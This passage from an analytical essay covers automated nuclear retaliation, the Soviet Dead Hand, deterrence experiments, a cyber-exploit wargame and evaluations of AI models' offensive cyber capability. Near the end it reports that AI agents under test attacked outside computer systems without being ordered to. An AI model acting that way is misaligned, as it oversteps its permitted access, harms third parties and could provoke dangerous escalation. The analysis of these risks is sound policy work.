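Governments can do something similar by making threats in public, putting missiles on high alert or letting junior commanders launch them. In each case somebody still has to choose to fire, and might refuse. A computer would fire regardless of the consequences unless its programmers had programmed it to consider them. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

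Schelling's other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump off the mountain unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe, since both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely. This threat is much easier to believe, because the climber only has to accept a risk of falling rather than decide to jump.

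Automation can create a risk of unintended attack, because software has faults, sensors misread things and hackers get into networks. A government that wants to leave something to chance can use that risk to deter an enemy, but one that wants to bind itself to retaliate needs a machine that fires whenever the enemy crosses a set line and never otherwise. Any real system would partly bind the government and partly leave the outcome to chance, and the government couldn't set the proportions precisely.

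### The Soviet Dead Hand

The closest any country is known to have come to an automated nuclear threat is the Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. It went as follows:

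1. The Soviet General Staff sent a message containing part of the launch codes to a radio station in the Moscow military district.
2. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site.
3. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order.
4. One of those missiles left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

Blair wrote that in a war, the General Staff's message would have allowed the station to act alone. If the station detected nuclear explosions nearby and lost contact with the General Staff, it would have assembled a launch order and sent it to rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would have flown for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order directly to missiles across the country without help from local crews.

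Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Blair thought a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures at the station. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would have triggered the launch without anyone needing to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). Schwartz and Horowitz write that the machine would have passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. That official could have refused, so on this account Perimeter was only partly an automated threat.

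Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized". If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the device that he later described as working.

The 1984 test, as Blair describes it, showed that a launch order could travel by rocket to a distant missile. That requires no sensors and no automatic decision, so the evidence for the relay is much better than the evidence for an automatic trigger. Both interview records are also summaries based on notes.

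Most accounts agree that Perimeter stayed off in normal times. Rijmenants (2010) summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, who said that leaders had to release a block before the sensors took control. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set off the system, he replied that it was not on and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

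That restriction may not have been much of a safeguard. Kataev said at the same interview that his department had considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. The Soviet Union also had a computer program called VRYAN for estimating the risk of an American first strike, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. If the leadership had shared the department's view, a system reserved for crises might have been switched on for years.

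Perimeter's current condition is also unclear. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who had interviewed a former Soviet colonel about it, said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was still in place in 2009 but on lower alert. A later Russian news report, based on an interview with a retired general and translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, claims in its headline that Russia has modernised the system.

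### The case for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, made the best-known case for an automated system of this kind in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and military AI were reducing the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send orders. They suggested that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, so that no enemy could hope to win by striking before the president could respond.

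They returned to the subject five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine and North Korea's expansion. This time they described their proposal more cautiously, as an AI-enabled command system that would partially address the problem.

The proposal met strong opposition. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described it as giving AI control of the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, thought that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Schwartz and Horowitz warn of hacking and system failure, citing the automated system on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner that caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who believe AI can make nuclear deterrence more stable, want a person to make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

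A further objection is that Perimeter solved a different problem. By most accounts, it waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A system meant to save American silo missiles from a fast attack would have to act on sensor reports before any warhead had landed, when a false alarm is still possible. If the United States relied on submarines instead, it would only need to ensure that someone survived to give an order and that the order could reach the submarines. A clear line of succession and better communications would help with both.

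Even a country that feared losing its leaders in the first few minutes of a war could choose a system that waited for nuclear explosions and then left a surviving officer to decide whether to retaliate.

### Guaranteeing retaliation and coercing an enemy

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) classify Perimeter as a fundamentally defensive system because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack. An enemy would already expect retaliation if anyone survived to order it. Perimeter makes retaliation more certain by helping with the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles, making and communicating the decision.

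Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about automation as a tool of coercion. Russia might invade Estonia or Poland, for example, and threaten an automatic nuclear attack if NATO intervened. NATO governments would normally doubt that Russia would risk its own destruction over a small neighbour, and Russia would automate the threat to overcome that doubt. A guarantee of retaliation strengthens MAD by making a first strike less attractive, but coercive automation would use the fear of mutual destruction to protect a conquest.

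The two uses also need different triggers. Nuclear explosions on a country's own soil are hard to mistake for anything else, especially if several kinds of instrument detect them. Strike aircraft take off every day, and their purpose is often unclear. But both uses could share much of the same equipment. A government that built a system for retaliation could later change the launch condition, and its rivals might not be able to tell.

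A guarantee of retaliation may also help a country's own leaders stay calm. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's finding that Perimeter was meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis. Like submarines at sea, it would have let the leader wait.

Surikov told Hines and colleagues in an interview that well-informed Soviet officials preferred to strike first, mainly because they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and still respond effectively. This doubt is the best argument for automating retaliation, since a system like Perimeter could relieve the pressure to launch on warning. However, no Soviet leader is known to have held off launching because of Perimeter, and it could have reassured only leaders who trusted it.

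### The Estonia experiments

No government has yet tried to coerce a nuclear power with an automated threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested a hypothetical one on British citizens and politicians. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other he had announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed the order in both versions, and in the automated one they also confirmed that the system was on.

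In the first study, in September 2023, 800 participants each read one version of the threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary one. Twenty per cent of the automated-threat group strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the ordinary-threat group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz think some of these supporters believed Russia was bluffing.

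The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. It left out the statement that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include a way for people to stop it. The automated threat again made nuclear use seem more likely. It also appeared to make people less willing to cross the line, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. The wording was the same as in the second study. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the ordinary one.

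| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In theory, automation makes people back down by making nuclear use seem more likely, but the MPs were more willing to back down even though they didn't think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure how likely nuclear use was when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Reading both versions could also have encouraged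 some MPs to give different answers, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research defending this method.

Their August 2026 commentary says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the first study clearly found both effects. In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirmed that the machine was on, which removed a major source of doubt. The experiments show that some people might respond to a threat they knew was automated, but a real government would first have to convince its enemy that its threat really was automated.

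### What the threat could cost each side

Automation could change the target's decision if it raises the perceived risk of a strike far enough. Suppose the target values what it is defending at 100 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear strike. It will resist if it thinks the chance of a strike is below 10 per cent (100 ÷ 1,000). If it thinks a human leader has a 5 per cent chance of firing, its expected loss from resisting is 50, so it resists. If automation raises that estimate to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 300 and the target yields.

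The machine also endangers its owner. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of launching by accident. Over 30 days, the chance of an accident is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.999^30). If the owner values the prize at 100 and would lose 1,000 in the resulting war, its expected loss from an accident is about 30, even if the target complies fully. That leaves an expected gain of about 70. Over a year, the chance of an accident would rise to about 31 per cent, and the expected loss would be about three times the value of the prize.

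The target might also refuse to yield. The owner would then face an expected loss of 300 from the threat, in addition to the 30 from possible accidents. If the owner gets nothing when the target resists, it can expect a net gain only if it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the target will yield. (If *y* is the probability of yielding, 100*y* − 300(1 − *y*) − 30 must be above zero.) Many people in the first study still wanted to cross the line, so the experiments give little reason for such confidence.

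Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the owner by making the target more willing to back down. That works only if backing down makes an accident less likely. If the machine will stay on for 30 days whatever the target does, backing down doesn't make the target any safer from accidents. If the owner would switch it off as soon as the target backed down, backing down would reduce the target's expected loss from accidents by 30, which is less than the 100 it would give up.

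At a daily accident risk of 1 per cent, the 30-day risk would be about 26 per cent, and yielding at once would reduce the target's expected loss by 260. The target would then yield even if it thought that crossing the line would never trigger the machine. Schelling's climber puts pressure on the other in the same way, by moving towards the edge. But the owner would face the same risk for as long as the target held out.

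### Hard cases

An enemy can't see what a rival's launch software will do, unlike a driver in a game of chicken who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the owner could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell the enemy privately. But a demonstration would only show that the system can fire, and the owner could change the software afterwards. Letting the enemy inspect the code would be more convincing, but the enemy might also learn how to disable the system.

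An automated threat can work even if the target is unsure that the machine is on. Suppose the target in the example believes that the machine would certainly fire if it were on, and that the leader would fire with a probability of 5 per cent if it were off. The target should yield if it sees more than about a 5 per cent chance that the machine is on. If the stake were worth 500 instead of 100, that figure would rise to about 47 per cent. A doubtful automated threat may therefore work over a minor stake but fail over something the target cares about deeply. Governments would also be tempted to bluff, because a false announcement carries no risk of an accidental launch by the machine. Other governments that understand this would have good reason to disbelieve real announcements too.

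Even a leader who really has automated a launch will probably want a hidden off-switch. If the enemy suspects one exists, the threat is only as believable as the leader's willingness to leave it alone. Automation would still change the default, because the weapons would launch if the leader did nothing, and this would matter most when the leader had only seconds to intervene. The second study faintly suggests that off-switches weaken these threats, since the effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer clear when the text did not rule out a human override. But the MPs read the same wording and were still more willing to back down.

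A system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. In The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to Soviet secretiveness and partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system. He thinks the more interesting reason is that its builders also wanted it to restrain their own side, and for that only Soviet leaders had to know about it. If American planners had attacked in the belief that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, Perimeter could have helped destroy the United States without having had a chance to deter the attack.

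Threats can deter only deliberate acts, and an enemy may cross a line by mistake. A NATO pilot might get lost near Estonia, or a commander might fire without orders. A false alarm or a faked attack could also trigger an automated response. A human leader could call the other side to ask what had happened before responding. The system's owner could program it to ignore small incidents, but an enemy that learned of this could keep its attacks just below the limit. Launching at the first sign of any attack would prevent this, but then even a minor mistake could trigger a launch.

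Two automated threats can coexist if neither side's ordinary behaviour sets off the other's machine. For example, two rivals might each have a system that fires only after nuclear explosions on its own soil. The risk of an accident would still be higher than with one machine. If each had a 0.1 per cent daily chance of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one accidental launch in 30 days would be about 6 per cent, and the warheads from such a launch would set off the other side's machine.

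Coercive threats are more likely to conflict with each other. Suppose Russia builds a machine that fires nuclear weapons if NATO aircraft attack Russian troops in Estonia, and NATO builds a system that automatically sends aircraft to attack Russian troops if they cross the border. A Russian invasion would then lead to nuclear war without any further decision by either side. Each side has a reason to commit first because it may expect the other to back down once it learns of the commitment, and both might commit before learning that the other had done so. If they had only promised to respond this way, either could still back out after the invasion began.

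## Whether machine-speed capabilities invite a first strike

Leaders who believe that the enemy is about to attack can start a nuclear war even without any automated threat. Under MAD, they have little to gain by striking first. A machine-speed capability could change this if it crippled the enemy's forces, or their command system, before anyone could order retaliation.

### When fear makes an attack worthwhile

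In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players' mutual fear of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect even if both understood how this could happen.

A simple version of the problem has two losses and a probability. A government that strikes first loses L1, the damage that the enemy's remaining weapons do in return, while one that waits loses L2 if the enemy attacks and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of an enemy attack is p, the average loss from waiting is p × L2. Striking first therefore has the smaller average loss when p × L2 is greater than L1, or equivalently when p is greater than L1/L2.

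Suppose a government's loss if the enemy strikes first (L2) is 100. Against an enemy with secure submarines, its loss from striking first (L1) might be 95, so it should strike first only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If a disarming capability cut L1 to 40, that threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

The enemy can do the same calculation. Suppose each government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already decided to attack. A government that hasn't decided to attack will do so only if it puts the chance of being attacked above its own threshold. Neither government knows the other's threshold exactly, so each treats every value from zero to twice the average as equally likely. If the average is 40 per cent, the threshold could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, and one-eighth of that range is below 10 per cent. Each government therefore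 adds one-eighth of the remaining 90 per cent to its estimate, which rises to about 21 per cent. But each knows that the other has reasoned in the same way and raised its estimate too, so its own estimate rises again.

| Step in the reasoning | Fear of attack, average threshold 0.95 | Fear of attack, average threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 21% |
| 2 | 17% | 34% |
| 3 | 18% | 48% |
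| 4 | 19% | 64% |
| 5 | 19% | 82% |
| 6 | 19% | 100% |

When the average threshold is 0.95, each step adds less than half as much fear as the one before, and the fear levels off at 19 per cent. (A government with a threshold above 1 would never strike first.) When the average is 0.40, the steps grow until both governments are certain of war, although neither has changed its aims or moved any missiles.

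This result depends on the assumption that some governments would strike at almost any hint of danger. If each government knew that the other's threshold was at least 20 per cent, a 10 per cent fear would lead neither to strike and would stay at 10 per cent. Two governments can therefore avoid the spiral even when both could gain a lot by striking first, provided each is confident the other isn't extremely nervous.

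The rule includes only two choices, striking and waiting, but a government could also send more submarines to sea or call the enemy's leader. It also does not account for what a government might learn by waiting, for example that a suspected attack is an exercise. The values of L1, L2 and p are all guesses, and a leader might refuse to kill millions of people whatever those values were.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that both sides usually lose so much in a war that some settlement would suit them better. Pre-emptive war breaks out when the advantage of striking first exceeds those losses, because no settlement is then better for both sides than attacking. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of acceptable settlements, so it can contribute to wars that start for other reasons.

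A government's estimate of p also depends on how it sets its warning system. As with submarine-detection software, missing fewer attacks generally means accepting more false alarms, a trade-off Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that fears being disarmed will accept more false alarms, and its low threshold makes them more dangerous.

### Hacking a nuclear command system

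An attacker can reduce L1 by destroying the enemy's weapons or by stopping the orders to fire them. The crew of an undamaged silo can't launch its missile without a valid order, so a cyberattack that blocks orders from the nuclear command system might give the attacker time to destroy the missile. AI could help by finding flaws in the system's software and building exploits, which are tools or methods that use such flaws to break in.

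An exploit works only while it is secret. The enemy can repair the flaw after discovering it, or remove it by accident in a routine update. If there is a 10 per cent chance of either happening each month, an exploit that works today has about a 28 per cent chance of still working in a year (0.9^12).

This gives the owner a reason to use the exploit early. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) connects this to what Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay have called the cyber commitment problem. An exploit may open a brief opportunity that is worth little unless other forces are ready to use it. A government may therefore move aircraft or missiles into position to attack before it closes.

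The temptation to strike first also depends on how far leaders trust the exploit. In the earlier example, suppose that striking first brings a loss of 40 if the exploit works and 95 if it fails. If the chance that it works is s, the expected loss is 95 − 55s. A leader who is 90 per cent confident in the exploit would strike if they thought an enemy attack more than about 46 per cent likely. If the true chance that the exploit works were 30 per cent, that threshold should be about 79 per cent. A leader who thinks an attack is 60 per cent likely would therefore strike because they overestimated the exploit. The loss from a failure could also exceed 95, since a bungled attack on the command system would warn the enemy that missiles might follow.

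Spying on a nuclear command system requires much the same access as attacking it. A government may have peaceful reasons to spy on a rival's system, such as checking that the rival isn't preparing to launch, but code that copies messages might later be used to block them. A government that finds an intruder in its system therefore learns what the enemy could do but very little about what it intends. It may conclude that the enemy now has less to lose by striking first, and raise its estimate of p.

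Even repairing an infected network can cause alarm. If the victim disconnects it and switches to backups that it normally saves for war, the intruder loses its view of the victim's forces just as the victim seems to be getting ready to fight.

Network layout also affects these dangers. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that highly centralized command networks are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. If most messages pass through a few points, an attacker has only a few targets to disable. The article adds that inadvertent escalation is more likely when networks are complicated or entangled with other systems, because an attacker may damage more than it meant to.

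In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay thinks most nuclear powers have some ability to attack command systems, but he stresses how hard it is to break in remotely and keep control without being noticed. He also warns that such attempts could confuse decision-makers in a crisis and lead to miscalculation. The number of possible ways to break into these systems may be growing. Schneider and colleagues note that in 2017 the United States began a modernization effort that included more than $77 billion to replace old analogue equipment in its nuclear command system with digital technology.

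### What players did with a cyber exploit

Schneider and colleagues tested how people would use an exploit of this kind in a wargame with 580 players in 115 groups. They ran it at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise. Each group acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country called Our State, with one player as head of state and the others as ministers or advisers.

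Our State and its neighbour, Other State, had similar economies, armed forces and nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up a revolt in a border region of Our State, claimed the region and said it would defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering a pre-emptive nuclear attack.

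The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Some groups had only an exploit that could stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons. Some had only a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had such an exploit against them. Others had both or neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were nearly identical. Each attack had a high probability of success, but nobody knew how long its effects or the access would last.

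| What the group had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Attacked the enemy's command system by computer, second crisis | Launched a nuclear attack, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No exploit | 28% | Just over 30% | 0% |

No group used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 21 per cent of the groups with only an exploit did so, as did 11 per cent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No group without an exploit did. If the groups were divided evenly among the conditions, these percentages represent only about six groups and three groups, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The difference between groups with an exploit and groups without one is harder to dismiss.

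Fear of being disarmed had less effect than many strategists expected. Among the players who had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. The decision rule may also explain their restraint. A vulnerability makes an enemy attack seem more likely, but it doesn't make the consequences of striking first any less severe, so the threshold for a first strike stays high unless the player also has an exploit, which lowers it.

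In the second crisis, 43 groups wrote plans that explicitly aimed to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty of these relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with air strikes or other military action, and four planned to attack the nuclear forces without it. Players often saw a cyberattack as less escalatory than bombing because it was covert. Other State might well have disagreed, since losing control of its nuclear weapons during a war would look like the first stage of a disarming strike.

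Several vulnerable groups made the crisis more dangerous in a different way, by giving junior commanders authority to launch or planning to automate retaliation. Some hoped this would deter Other State from using its exploit. One group ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State successfully attacked the command system, even if the attack was not nuclear, and planned to tell Other State about the order. Under that order, a spy whose software accidentally crashed part of the system could have started a nuclear war.

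Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. Their evidence for overconfidence is weaker than their evidence that the exploit changed behaviour. They had told players that the exploit would probably work, so players who relied on it were only believing their briefing. Better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the groups without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis.

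The researchers deliberately gave players an unusually powerful exploit. They say a real one is unlikely to work so well unless the enemy has a highly centralized command system with very few backups. The game also had no opposing players, so nobody retaliated or told the players they had misread a signal. The game shows what people might try if they believed they had such an exploit, but not how often a government will have one.

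### How good AI has become at cyberattack

The wargame tested human decisions about cyber weapons and did not involve AI. AI matters here because it might find more exploits than human hackers can, and find them faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked this ability by measuring how long its test tasks would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that the length of task leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models had exceeded that trend. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

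In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a secure web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

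OpenAI was judging its own product, but outside tests support its assessment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on current commercial software and hardware in which the testers had planted no flaws. Astra succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy tasks, compared with 14 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At the next level of difficulty, it succeeded at 30 per cent, twice the older model's rate.

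AISI reported a stronger result in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the computers in its research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

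The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers. The network had automatic protection but no security staff watching it, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

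AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might do more with a larger budget, better tools or a human guide.

### From a test network to a nuclear one

Breaking into a nuclear command system would be much harder than taking over Zero Energy. The models in the AISI test could experiment for hours on familiar kinds of software with nobody trying to stop them. An attacker would struggle to get a copy of secret military software to practise on. If the network is not connected to the internet, the attacker would also need another way in, such as a dishonest employee or tampered equipment.

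Success would also be harder to recognise. In the test, a model succeeded when it recovered one administrator's password data. An attacker planning a nuclear strike would need to know that no missile crew could receive an order by any route before the warheads landed. Even control of a whole network wouldn't rule out backup radios that the attacker had never detected, or orders for crews to retaliate if they lost contact with the capital.

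The test results can still affect nuclear stability because governments have to guess how much better a rival's secret capabilities are. A model that costs $168 a run can search many contractors, suppliers and support networks for weak points, even if it can't get into the command system. Leaders who read about a new result every few months may start to doubt that their orders would get through, whether or not the doubt is justified.

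More attackers may also gain these abilities soon. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. A small state or criminal group could then break into a nuclear power's military networks during a crisis, and the victim might blame its main rival.

In 2026, AI agents under test attacked outside computer systems without anyone ordering them to, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra*. If an agent did the same to a contractor for a country's missile forces during a crisis, that country's government might take the intrusion for preparation for war before the agent's owner knew about it. If this raised the government's estimated probability of being attacked from 0.30 to 0.45, a government with a threshold of 0.95 would still wait, while one with a threshold of 0.40 would have reason to strike first.

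Schelling worried about outside interference of this kind long before AI could cause it. His 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* discussed how accidents, false alarms or deliberate mischief might start a war. It proposed the familiar remedy of forces that can survive an attack, which would also give the victim of a rogue AI agent time to find out who or what had broken in.

### Why a first strike may still be unlikely

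Countries have rarely fought pre-emptive wars. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, cites a study by Dan Reiter that found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967. The essay attributes this partly to uncertainty, because governments can seldom tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself, and so can seldom be confident that war is unavoidable. According to Game Theory 101, such wars are also rare because the advantages of striking first rarely outweigh the losses from war.

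This record is reassuring about human caution but is weaker evidence about a new technology. Under the decision rule, pre-emptive wars should be rare whenever L1 is close to L2, as it has usually been between nuclear powers with secure forces, but AI could widen the gap. None of Reiter's three cases shows what leaders would do if they believed they could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal for a few hours.

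The wargame's evidence on this is mixed. Most groups with an exploit launched no nuclear attack even after an invasion, and one player lost the position of head of state after pushing for nuclear use. But most of these groups used the exploit, which might have led a real enemy to launch.

Uncertainty about whether an exploit will work should make governments more cautious than the players were. A general can count missiles and test engines, but can't be sure that a rival hasn't just repaired the flaw an exploit depends on. But leaders may not feel as uncertain as they should. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that some new technologies may make decision-makers overconfident in a crisis, though it also says such technologies could contribute to stability. An AI system that found the flaw, wrote the exploit and then estimated its chance of success could add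 to that overconfidence if nobody had time to check the estimate.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. AISI describes a project in which one model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user of a computing system reach other users' data. The model's work cost less than £150, and engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack. The owner of a nuclear command system can let a model examine the system's software and designs directly, while an attacker has to start with whatever it can steal or guess.

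Defenders must also repair the flaws they find, however. The NCSC advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, but a nuclear force may be unable to do that safely, because a faulty repair could stop a valid order or send a false one. A defender that needs three months to test a repair may feel more vulnerable during that time than it did before it knew about the flaw.

Better defence could also increase the temptation to use an exploit early. If the monthly chance of losing the exploit rose from 10 to 50 per cent, its chance of lasting three months would fall from about 73 to 13 per cent. Military planners would be foolish to base a war plan on something so unreliable. But a leader in a crisis who hears that the exploit works today, and probably won't next month, has a stronger reason to use it now. AI-assisted defence therefore discourages long-term reliance on cyberattack more clearly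 than it discourages a sudden attack in a crisis.

Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading command networks over more sites and giving messages more routes between them. An attacker would then have to disable many connections at once, and would be less sure that the attack had worked. The defender doesn't need to find every flaw, and avoids the dangers of giving launch authority to junior commanders or machines.

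Governments could agree to leave each other's nuclear command systems alone, but they would struggle to verify compliance. Exploits are harder for inspectors to count than missile silos because a government can hide one in a few files and deny that it exists. Schneider and colleagues think policymakers may have to limit their own cyberattacks on nuclear systems without being able to check whether their rivals are doing the same.

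## Whether the damage can be undone, and why that matters for restraint

Players in the wargame often saw a cyberattack as less provocative than bombing. Leaders might also prefer a cyberattack because they think they can stop it once it starts, or because engineers can restore a network more fully than anyone can restore a bombed city. This preference would make some wars less destructive, but it could also make them easier to start.

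### Four kinds of irreversibility

A weapon can be irreversible because nobody can recall it or because nobody can repair the damage it does. Retaliation is irreversible if nobody can call it off once an attack has triggered it. A capability is irreversible if its owner can't give it up, or can't convince anyone that it has done so.

| | Can anyone recall it? | Can anyone repair the damage? | Can anyone call off retaliation against it? | Can its owner give it up? |
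|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | No | No | Yes, until crews fire | Yes, and inspectors can check much of it |
| Drone swarm | Only while it can receive orders | Often, except for deaths | Yes, if people control the response | The drones, yes; the software, hardly |
| Cyberattack | Sometimes | Often | Yes, if people control the response | Only by revealing the flaw it uses |
| Automated command chain | Only with an off-switch and enough time | Depends on what it fires | Not if the other side's chain is automatic too | Yes, but rivals can't easily check |

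Nuclear missiles are the least reversible weapons once fired, but they are among the easiest to give up in a way that others can verify. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and then let international inspectors examine what remained of the programme.

A commander can recall a drone swarm only while it can receive orders. Jamming can block those orders, so designers build drones that can carry on without them. This makes the swarm harder to disrupt, but it also means that its owner can rely less on being able to stop it.

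Cyberattacks vary more in how reversible they are. An attacker can hand over the key to files it has encrypted, but has no equivalent way to restore files it has wiped. Self-spreading malware may also travel further than its creators intended, as Russia's NotPetya did in 2017 when it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. An attacker can permanently give up an exploit by telling the victim about the flaw, but can't prove that it has no other exploits.

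An automated command chain, in which computers turn a warning into an order and the order into a launch, does no damage until a weapon fires. But it can let a reversible attack trigger an irreversible one. If malware shuts down a country's early-warning radars, technicians might restart them the next morning, but by then its automated system might have launched the country's missiles. Such a system can also become hard to give up, because armed forces that have relied on it for years may no longer have enough people trained to do the work without it.

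### Why milder weapons can make war more likely

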